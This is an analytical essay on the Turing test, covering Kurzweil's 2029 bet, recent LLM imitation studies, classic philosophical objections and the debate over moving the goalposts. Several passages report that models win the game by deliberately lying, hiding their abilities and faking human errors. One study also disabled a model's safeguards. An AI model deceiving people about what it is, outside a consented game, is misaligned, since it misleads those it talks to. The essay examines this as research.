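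Differences in wording can't explain the whole gap, since one of the Manifold markets used the same question as Metaculus. The Metaculus figure may also be too high. Other forecasters on the site predicted when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with informed judges who were trying to expose it. Their median answer was May 2029, with a one-in-four chance of late 2033 or later. That implies a chance of less than 75% by the end of 2029, unless the bet's test is easier than theirs. All these figures are about a year old, and AI has improved a lot since.

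### No single day

The record supports Kurzweil's claim that no single day would mark the pass. The winner of the 1991 Loebner Prize contest had already passed by the 30% criterion. Jones and Bergen reported passes by the chance criterion for GPT-4 in a two-party test in 2024 and for GPT-4.5 in a three-party test in 2025. Nobody has yet run a test under the rules of the bet. Announcements of a pass have also continued. The University of Reading announced in 2014 that the test had been passed for the first time, and in The Week, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two LLMs had passed it.

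This was a fairly safe prediction in 2005, however, because PARRY and the first Loebner Prize winner had already prompted similar disputes. Kurzweil added that such disputes arose from the lack of an agreed definition and would continue as programs improved.

His explanation is also incomplete, because different definitions produce different dates only if machines improve gradually. If machines had gone straight from Goostman's level to fooling experts for two hours, they would have met nearly everyone's definition at once.

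### Disputed or debunked?

Kurzweil was right that knowledgeable observers, including himself, would debunk Goostman. Anyone could do the same by asking it a simple question about marbles or camels.

The tests of LLMs have gone differently. No critic has shown that the judges in Jones and Bergen's study could tell GPT-4.5 from a person. Critics have objected to the persona prompts, the short games and the judges' lack of incentives, and Marcus passes on doubts that the researcher Toby Ord raised after reading the details of a study, but these are mostly arguments about how hard the test should be. Even Marcus, a persistent critic of such claims, concedes in his title that AI has "(sort of)" passed. Temtsin and colleagues did find that judges could identify an LLM, but it was an older model with a different prompt.

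People still dispute every announcement, but saying they have debunked the recent ones would be an exaggeration. Kurzweil's defenders could reply that he was writing only about early claims, and that a claim which survives criticism isn't early. That would make his prediction true by definition, since it would exclude any claim that wasn't debunked.

### Can anyone check when the threshold was passed?

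There is no consensus yet that a machine has passed the Turing test, so nobody can say whether consensus will come long after the first real pass. In January 2026, Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, described three camps: people who think LLMs have passed and infer that they show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. A month later, a comment in the journal Nature sided with those who think they have passed. Turing had asked whether machines could pass themselves off as human, and the answer now "looks like 'yes'", according to the text reproduced in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

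Researchers have other ways to measure AI, so people may stop arguing about the Turing test without ever reaching a consensus. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, states that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

Kurzweil wrote that the definition varies from person to person, but then referred to "the actual threshold" as if there were only one. If people use different definitions, each with its own threshold, they will give different dates for the pass even after they all agree that it has happened.

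The claim can be defended by assuming that each person is convinced once a machine meets their own standard. But that assumption makes the claim almost bound to be true, whatever happens in AI, because machines will meet the looser standards before the strict ones that a broad consensus requires. The only part that could be wrong is "long", and Kurzweil gave no number of years.

Researchers could check the claim if they chose the test in advance. For example, they could wait until most experts agree that machines have passed, then run the bet's two-hour interviews with models from earlier years. If a model from 2025 passed and the consensus came in 2035, Kurzweil would have been right, and the consensus would have come about ten years late. This would work only for models that are still available. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, but Meta published the LLaMa-3.1 model that Jones and Bergen tested,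 so anyone with enough computing power can still run it. The judges would also be a problem, because people in 2035 will have had ten more years' experience with chatbots than the people the model originally fooled.

### Are his predictions too elastic?

The science journalist John Rennie complained in 2010 that most of Kurzweil's forecasts have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable" (IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*). For example, Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough for people to wear in their clothes. This was wrong if taken literally, and if it meant only that people would carry small devices such as smartphones, it was right but unimpressive, because shops already sold such devices in 2005.

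Rennie also objected to how Kurzweil graded his own predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and rated 89 "entirely correct", another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, and only one simply wrong. When a blogger argued that seven of the predictions had failed, Kurzweil defended several of them by their exact wording. For instance, he had written that glasses would project images into people's eyes, but not that such glasses would be common. He also objected, reasonably, that seven predictions out of 108 were an unfair sample, but this doesn't show that the seven were correct.

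The passage on page 295 has the same weakness as the forecast about disappearing computers. If most experts agree in 2035 that a machine has passed, Kurzweil could say that one had really passed by 2029, as he forecast, and that everyone else took six years to recognize it. EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), a review of his sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*, also says that whether his 2029 forecasts come true depends on how one defines the terms.

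Kurzweil has also come to put less weight on the test. In 2014 he wrote that, with the right rules, it was "the right assessment of human-level intelligence in a machine". In a later interview, automatically transcribed on Coconote, he apparently called it "not that significant" compared with AGI, which he also expects in 2029. He reasoned that a computer now has to hide its abilities to pass for a person, because no human can write a good essay on any subject in 15 seconds. He makes the same point in his 2024 book, according to Wink's reading notes, published as *The Singularity is Nearer*. This is a sensible observation about LLMs, but it would also let Kurzweil dismiss a failure in the test.

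Kurzweil has been much firmer about the date than Rennie's criticism would suggest. He has kept to 2029 since 1999, when most experts thought it absurdly early. In June 2024 Gary Marcus wrote that Kurzweil seemed to have postponed his forecast for AGI to about 2032. Kurzweil emailed him to say that he had "not revised and not redefined" it, and that his remark had been about matching the best human poets, which is harder. Marcus published the correction in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024) and praised him for standing by his position.

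The bet is also a good answer to the charge of elasticity, because Kurzweil can't decide its outcome alone. Wink's notes present its rules as Kurzweil's remedy for the habit of raising the standard whenever machines improve, but the rules also limit his own excuses. To win, he needs the votes by a fixed date from judges he doesn't choose alone, and Kapor has an equal say in the remaining details. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, even if most people believe by then that one could have.

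## What would passing the test show?

Shieber points out that whether a machine has passed the Turing test is independent of whether a pass would show intelligence. Someone can expect machines to pass one day and still deny that those machines will think. Like Turing and most philosophers who write about the test, Shieber uses "intelligent" to mean capable of thought rather than clever.

People disputed what passing the test would mean long before any program credibly passed it. In 1949, the year before Turing described his game, Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. In 1964, two years before Weizenbaum published ELIZA, the philosopher Keith Gunderson argued that the test ignores something essential to thinking. The best-known objections followed between 1980 and 1995, when no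 program could keep up an open conversation, so they were not invented to explain away the success of LLMs.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

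People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

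The machine can reply to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Someone who saw only one board might think he was a genius until they learned his method. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

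The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggested ways to shrink it, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or adding some of ELIZA's tricks, but admitted that these would only postpone the explosion in size.

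Block's reply succeeds against the test as a definition of intelligence, but weakens it much less as evidence, because any machine that actually passes must be physically possible. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges typically sent each partner about four messages. By Block's estimate of the number of sentences, a machine that stored one reply for every possible sequence of four messages would need about 10⁶⁰ replies, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed by the chance criterion in those games, has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so it must work out its replies in some other way. This rules out the one method that Block showed to be mindless, but doesn't prove that the model thinks.

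Someone could also amend the definition to count only machines that avoid the explosion as intelligent. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He seems right. In another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) argues that the look-up machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

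Block wrote that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. So on his view, to know whether an LLM is intelligent, we have to study how it works as well as what it says.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had made a broader argument in 1980, that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and copy out replies that Chinese speakers can't distinguish from a native's. The room would pass a Turing test in Chinese, yet Searle wouldn't understand a word. He argued that the same is true of a computer, because it also handles symbols only by their form.

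The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese by itself. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this assumes its conclusion, because the memorised program might understand things that the man running it doesn't.

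Daniel Dennett, who later chaired the Loebner Prize committee, objected that Searle's story persuades readers by making them picture something too simple. They imagine a man shuffling a few slips of paper, but a program that could discuss anything in Chinese would need vast knowledge and an enormous number of steps. This is a good reason to distrust one's first reaction to the story, though it doesn't show that the system would understand Chinese.

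Searle grants that the machine performs perfectly, so no Turing test result can count for or against his argument. Someone who accepts it has no reason to change their mind if a model wins every game for ten hours. Block's argument rules out one way of producing replies, but Searle's applies to every program, so learning how an LLM works wouldn't change their mind either.

### French's subconscious associations

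Robert French, a cognitive scientist, had the opposite worry, that the test is too hard. In 1990 he argued that judges could expose any machine that had not lived as a human, however intelligent it was, and he repeated the claim in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000). Over a lifetime, people build up a network of associations that they are mostly unaware of, and French proposed "subcognitive" questions to probe it. One of his 1990 examples is to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Few people could explain their ratings, but most would find the name much better for the bear.

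A judge could ask a sample of people a set of such questions beforehand, then see which partner's ratings were closer to theirs. French thought this could reveal even physical differences between the partners. If so, a machine could fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, and passing would require something much more specific than thought.

The best reply to French is that a machine may not need to live a human life to acquire these associations, because people leave traces of them in their writing, and LLMs learn from an enormous amount of it. Unlike Searle's argument, French's depends on a factual claim that an experiment could test. The live tests of LLMs so far haven't tested it, because judges chatted as they liked instead of working from a set of questions with known human answers.

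### Hayes and Ford on deception

In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that AI researchers should stop treating the test as a goal. They wrote that to win, a machine would have to keep track of the impression it was making, hide any inhuman talents and cast suspicion on its human opponent, as well as talk like a human. They mentioned a Loebner Prize winner that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. They called a machine built for such a game "an artificial con artist" and compared building one to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

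Thirty years later, Jones and Bergen, who ran the three-party study, described the test in similar terms. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "a game about lying for the models", and that models seem very good at it. Bergen said the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a human would make, not by showing how much they knew.

These remarks support Hayes and Ford's description of the game, but deception can take intelligence. To mislead a skilled judge, a machine has to work out what the judge expects and which answers would arouse suspicion. The need to lie is therefore a better reason to think the test unfair to honest machines than to think it easy for unintelligent ones. This doesn't apply when a machine's makers have worked out the deception for it, as with the Loebner winner's typing errors. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt also supplied part of the strategy, although ChatGPT 5.2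 wrote nearly all of its own prompt in the Finnish study. Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992) had already defended indistinguishability as a scientific criterion.

Hayes and Ford's other main charge was that the game "does not have a stable endpoint". They wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because someone can always ask what would have happened if the experimenter had looked harder. If a judge finds no difference, either the machine is intelligent or the judge didn't ask the right questions, and nobody has a complete list of those. Their example was Turing's game between a man and a woman. Researchers had found that American women use more colour words than men, so a judge who knew this could catch a man who wrote "red" where a woman might write "crimson". The man could learn to avoid that mistake, but another study might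 then find another difference.

Experiments have shown that statistical versions of the test can detect partial success. In the three-party study, for example, win rates ranged from 21% to 73%. Hayes and Ford had also argued earlier that the test can detect only complete success, and Whitby (1996) called it all or nothing in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*. Shieber made a more accurate version of this complaint, that a machine's makers can't tell from its failure which ability it lacks.

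Critics can still object that the judges didn't ask the right questions. Running more games or adding a control program such as ELIZA can't show that better questions would have failed to expose the machine. This makes it hard to prove that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, but it doesn't rule out a more modest claim, such as that ordinary people can't identify GPT-4.5 in five minutes.

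### Turing's defence and Dennett's

Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so he replaced it with the question of whether a machine could pass his test. Someone who accepts this replacement would treat a pass as answering the only clear question, and would not go on to ask whether the machine really thinks.

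Turing also replied to Jefferson in the 1950 paper. If we can't say that a machine thinks without knowing what it feels, he argued, then the only way to be sure is to be the machine. By the same standard, nobody can be sure that other people think. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends the wording of a sonnet it has written. When asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine replies that the line wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a long series of such answers as parroting.

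This is a strong reply to Searle, because he must then justify holding machines to a stricter standard than his neighbours. One justification is that other people have brains like ours and learned to speak as we did, so we have evidence beyond their conversation. An LLM shares neither trait with us. Block's chess player also shows that we sometimes stop crediting even a person with intelligence once we learn how they did it.

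In 1985, Dennett defended the test without giving up the original question. He accepted that machines either think or don't, and argued that the test is an excellent way to find out. He compared it to an orchestra auditioning musicians behind a screen so that their appearance can't sway the judges. He thought nothing could win the game against a good judge unless it could also do countless other clearly intelligent things, because open conversation can draw on almost any of them. On this view, passing is very good evidence of thought, much as passing a short driving test is good evidence that someone can drive.

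Dennett defended the test only on the condition that the judge is free to ask anything and actually probes, so he wasn't defending every experiment that someone calls a Turing test. His later complaint about the Loebner Prize's rules is consistent with this condition.

### Does skill at imitation go with other abilities?

Dennett's defence implies that machines that win should be good at other things too. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) reports that skill at imitating humans had little correlation with ordinary measures of AI performance. The study collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models and ran 72,191 "Turing-like" tests on them with 1,916 human judges. Zhang and colleagues say they did not intend it to measure intelligence.

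*Can Machines Imitate Humans*, a September 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, covers six tasks: captioning images, naming a word that another word brings to mind, conversing, naming an image's main colour, listing the objects in it, and moving one's eyes across it. In most tests, a judge saw one finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Each score is the average of the judges' accuracy on humans and on machines, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The judges scored 0.57 for captions and conversations and 0.53 for word associations. They were only slightly more accurate in the other three tasks.

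The finding about correlation is much narrower than the size of the study suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared imitation directly with standard scores only for image captions, where the scores measure how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote. One model, GIT, had a higher standard score than another, BLIP, but was worse at passing for human. Some other pairs of models were about equally good at imitation but had different standard scores. But this comparison covered only about nine models, and with nine, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.67 to be statistically significant. In the object-listing task, the best imitator also had excellent standard scores.

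The general point still holds, because being right is different from being humanlike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog so well hidden in a picture that people take it for a wolf. A machine that also answers "wolf" is wrong but has imitated people perfectly.

In Jones and Bergen's study, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, though it is very unlikely to have made the model twice as intelligent. This suggests that a win rate is a poor measure of how capable a model is.

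None of this refutes Dennett's claim that a winner must have many other abilities, because he didn't claim that a machine with many abilities must win. A machine that won without them would be evidence against him. Blenderbot, an older chatbot from Facebook, comes close. When Zhang and colleagues showed judges conversations between two AI models, the judges took Blenderbot for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the speakers in conversations between two humans. Blenderbot was also a slightly better imitator than the more capable GPT-3.5.

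But those judges only read transcripts. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question GPT-3.5 and a human live, with up to 20 exchanges, the judges identified the machine every time, even when the human was pretending to be a machine. The researchers suspect that this was partly because of the model's safety training, which led it, for example, to refuse a question and explain that it was an AI. When they tested LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, judges began to make mistakes, though fewer as the conversation went on. This supports Dennett's insistence on judges who probe. It also suggests that passing a passive test, as PARRY did in 1972, shows very little about intelligence.

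The study also comes closest to testing French's claim. In the word-association task, judges correctly recognised 58% of the human associations and 47% of the machines', so they could barely tell them apart, even though none of the models had lived a human life. Simple statistical classifiers trained on examples did far better, so the machines' associations still differed from people's. French's judge, who compares many answers with survey results, would work more like these classifiers than like someone looking at a single word. The result therefore counts against the idea that associations would reveal a machine in casual conversation, but it leaves open whether a judge using French's method could identify one. Most of the models in this task date from GPT-3 or earlier, so current models might do better.

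### Humanlikeness and membership

Bergen instead concludes from the LLM results that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He told UC San Diego that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "the real issue isn't raw brainpower". His view fits how the models won. It also fits how judges tried to catch them, since far more judges made small talk than asked about knowledge or reasoning.

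Even "humanlikeness" may be too strong a term for what the test measures, because judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in nearly three-quarters of games. The win rate measures how human a partner seems to a particular group of judges, whose idea of how humans behave may be wrong.

Sociologists had used imitation games to study human groups for about twenty years before Segersven and Henttonen tested an LLM in Finnish. Harry Collins and his colleagues pioneered this work, in which a member of a group questions another member and an outsider who is pretending to belong. In an early experiment, colour-blind people were good at passing for people with normal colour vision, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch were much worse at pretending to have it, since few had heard much talk about it. Collins concluded that someone can learn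 to talk like a member of a group without being able to do everything its members do, and he regarded this ability as a real form of expertise.

In this tradition, passing shows that the imitator is credible as a member of a particular social world, and the result depends on the judges as well as the imitator. Segersven and Henttonen explain that judges identify an outsider when their ability to tell members from non-members exceeds the outsider's fluency. A pass can therefore mean the imitator is very good or the judges are poor, and the score alone can't show which. The choice of judges also mattered in a study by Zhang and colleagues, where 33 AI experts were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones.

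Segersven and Henttonen think this view answers a complaint they attribute to Searle and Block, that passing shows only surface mimicry. Fluent conversation normally depends on knowledge that people pick up over years in a community and never write down, so passing requires more competence than the complaint implies. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks imitation is easy, but it doesn't answer Searle, who had already granted that his Chinese room was competent and denied only that it understood.

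The Finnish result also raises a difficulty for the sociologists, because judges were right only about half the time even though ChatGPT 5.2 had never taken part in Finnish life. Perhaps a model can learn more of a community's unwritten knowledge from text than sociologists expected. But the judges' misplaced trust in colloquial Finnish may explain much of the result. In an earlier imitation game, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass for majority Finns. This doesn't show that the model was more convincing than they were, because its judges were looking for a machine rather than for someone from another community, as the Somalis' judges were.

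## When is a changed criterion a correction, and when is it moving the goalposts?

People who deny that passing the Turing test shows intelligence are often accused of moving the goalposts, which means changing the criterion for success after a machine has met it, without a reason they could have given before. The accusation is sometimes fair. But if the way a machine meets a criterion shows that the criterion was bad, changing it is a correction.

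### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained for decades about the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think* that other fields absorb each successful program, leaving AI researchers with only the problems that nobody has solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it "just computation". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". If Tesler was right, no machine could ever count as intelligent, because each ability would drop out of the definition as soon as a machine acquired it.

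Turing made a similar point in a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves (2025) in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. He wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might consider a machine intelligent, while another who had worked out the rules of its behaviour would not. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted ordinary judges partly because he expected experts to explain the machine's intelligence away.

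Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that people have moved the goalposts for LLMs. Its writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, reports a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. He adds that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. The friend's argument is hard to dismiss, since a program that discusses science fluently and drafts a serviceable will does look like what people in 1995 meant by AI. But they would probably have assumed that it also had the other abilities of a person who can do those things, and they might have changed their minds on finding that some were missing, much as happened with chess.

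### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that a program that only played chess would never be able to beat everyone at it. Programs might one day do so, he wrote, but they would have general intelligence, and one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match. Hofstadter said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, "I used to think chess required thought", and that he now realised it didn't. He had once ranked chess with composing music and writing literature, but now thought it lacked their emotional depth. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

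In 1979 Hofstadter had also written down what else he expected a champion program to be able to do, and Deep Blue could do none of it. This makes his change of mind, which came even before the machine won a match, a less clear example of the AI effect than it first appears. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Hofstadter didn't hide that his forecast had failed. According to Times Higher Education's *Why being stranded is so inspiring*, a review of the book's anniversary edition, the "completely wrong" chess prediction was one of the passages he had been tempted to update.

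Critics of Deep Blue mainly complained that it won by brute force and that it could do nothing else. Kasparov recalled in The New York Review of Books that AI researchers were dismayed by the way it won, because their predecessors had dreamed of a machine with human creativity and intuition, and Deep Blue instead evaluated 200 million moves a second.

The complaint about brute force is the weaker of the two. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, answered that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron in a grandmaster's brain understands nothing about chess. Grandmasters may work partly by comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied. They would call this insight because they aren't aware of doing it, but people would call the same process blind in a computer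 because they could watch it check each position.

McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison the year before to argue the opposite, that a machine can play chess without deep thinking just as it can fly without flapping. The comparison can't settle the matter because they disagreed about whether "thinking" means a result, as "flying" does, or a particular way of reaching it.

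McDermott accepted the other complaint, that Deep Blue was too narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won, and McDermott, who thought breadth was the essence of intelligence, called it "a little bit" intelligent.

People dismissed chess as a test of machine intelligence long before a computer could play it well. Gonçalves writes that Turing was happy to use it as a first testbed until 1949, when his opponents called it unimpressive because it follows fixed rules. Two of his critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist Michael Polanyi, wanted to see a machine master human language. So the Turing test was partly a response to a change of criterion.

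Not everyone changed their minds about chess. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He was wrong about the date, but in 1996 he said that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking". John Searle called chess mathematically trivial and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, but he had denied since his Chinese room argument of 1980 that running any program could amount to understanding. If the public hears mostly from people like Simon before a machine succeeds and from people like Searle afterwards, the goalposts will seem to move even though neither man has changed his criterion. Anyone who alleges that the goalposts have moved therefore has to name someone who held the old criterion.

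### Does news about AI change people's criteria?

The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) tested the AI effect in five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with ten human attributes that AI shares, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that they considered distinctive to humans, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. When 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute, they put humans ahead on all 20, but by much less on the shared ones.

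In the main experiment, the researchers had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rate how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the AI group rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree group did. The researchers found the same effect when they simply told participants that AI was improving.

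Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but people did not. Santoro said participants "didn't say logic is less central to human nature" just because machines had become better at it. The AI effect as McCorduck and Tesler described it is this kind of downgrading, so the experiments support a milder claim, that people who feel threatened by AI put more weight on whatever it still lacks.

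The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can come to think love is more essential after reading about AI and still count skill at logic as intelligence. Unlike Hofstadter, none of the participants had committed to a criterion that a machine then met. A summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology leaves open whether people who routinely use AI tools still feel threatened.

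The results give a reason to be suspicious of criteria that people adopt just after a machine succeeds, but they can't show that any particular criterion is wrong, because someone who wants to find a flaw may still find a real one.

### Tests as proxies

Changing a criterion is a correction if a machine can meet it without the abilities it was supposed to indicate. The Turing test uses success in a parlour game, which is easy to observe, as a proxy for abilities that are harder to observe. A proxy that works for people can fail for machines. For example, any person who can beat a grandmaster knows what checkmate is, but Deep Blue beat one without this knowledge.

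In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière gives a reason to expect such failures. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and AI companies have strong incentives to target well-known tests. He recommends studying the mechanisms inside AI systems instead of pursuing high scores.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Researchers have already tried to replace the Turing test with a better proxy, but the replacement failed. Computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped Levesque develop it, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

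A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two. Each contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two things. Changing the word changes which one it means, as in Levesque's best-known example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

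Readers take "it" to mean the trophy if the last word is "large", but the suitcase if the last word is "small". Grammar doesn't settle this, so readers rely, usually without noticing, on knowing that a large object won't fit into a small container.

The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks the program what is too large, or too small. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" for either sentence, so it would average 50%. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that stays the same in both sentences. Levesque's rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together. For example, they excluded a sentence about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

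Levesque argued that this would be a better test of understanding than Turing's because it was trivial to mark and hard to game, with no judge to win over and no need for a persona. He and his colleagues thought the Loebner contests were of dubious worth and Eugene Goostman was clearly unintelligent. People answer about 95% of the questions correctly and a program that guesses gets 50%, so a hundred questions are plenty to tell them apart.

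Programs did badly at first. In the challenge's only competition, in 2016, six systems tried 60 similar pronoun problems. The best scored 58%, and most of the others did no better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance score on the original collection was only 57.1%, in 2018. Kocijan and other researchers then reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November.

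These programs were neural networks that had learned from huge amounts of text before the researchers trained them further on pronoun problems. The challenge's creators had seen no point in training a program specifically on Winograd schemas, because they wanted to test programs that could already handle pronouns in general.

Good schemas are very hard to write, which was part of the problem. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Other researchers later found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so the word "repaired" suggests the roof. But this flaw explains little of the final result. A program that answered all 37 correctly and guessed the other 236 would average about 57%, far below 90%.

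Kocijan and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Elazar and others, who argued that lenient scoring and knowledge picked up from training text had inflated the programs' scores. When Elazar's group corrected for these problems, the scores dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't explain why, or even pick the right explanation from a list.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas "is not a surrogate" for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. They admitted that several people had warned them. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Two months later the computer scientist Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first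 program that did much better than chance.

Their conclusion looks right for the programs of 2019, but their examples of poor common sense date from 2022 or earlier. Like the winning programs, the LLMs that can now hold open conversations learned mainly from huge amounts of text. Success on Winograd schemas may therefore have been a better sign of future progress than the challenge's creators acknowledged, even though it was a poor measure of what the winning programs understood.

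### Four checks

Four questions help to distinguish a correction from an excuse:

- Did anyone publish the objection before a machine passed?
- Does the objection have a reason independent of the result?
- Did the pass bring the abilities that people expected to come with it?
- Does the critic now commit to a new criterion?

None of these questions is decisive alone. An objection can be right or wrong whether someone first raised it before or after a pass. The question about abilities matters most because it concerns whether the test worked, while the others mainly concern whether the critic is being honest.

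| | Chess | Turing test | Winograd schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before? | Raised in 1949, but Hofstadter had expected the opposite | Yes, from 1964 | Raised from 2011, at first in private |
| Independent reason? | Yes for narrowness, doubtful for brute force | Usually | Yes |
| Expected abilities? | No | Not with Goostman, many with LLMs | No, judging by evidence up to 2022 |
| New criterion? | Music and literature, for Hofstadter | From some critics | Only loosely |

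#### Chess

The timing counts against Hofstadter, because he later dropped a view he had held in 1979. But dropping it was a correction, because the abilities he had expected were missing. He also named a new criterion in 1996, saying that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level.

Hofstadter then tried something like this test on EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote pieces in the style of famous composers. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty took EMI's piece for the Chopin. An imitation of Chopin is less than the original art Hofstadter had in mind, but he did not dismiss the result. In the title of his essay about the program, he wrote of doing his best "not to flinch".

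#### The Turing test

The timing of the objections favours the critics, who have been publishing them since 1964. In 2015, after Goostman's supposed pass but ten years before GPT-4.5's, about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to plan new tests. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* reports that many of them wanted to retire Turing's. José Hernández-Orallo, who helped to write a recent proposal for replacing the test, had already argued for moving beyond it in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020). The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger against anyone who accepted the test until 2025 and then dropped it.

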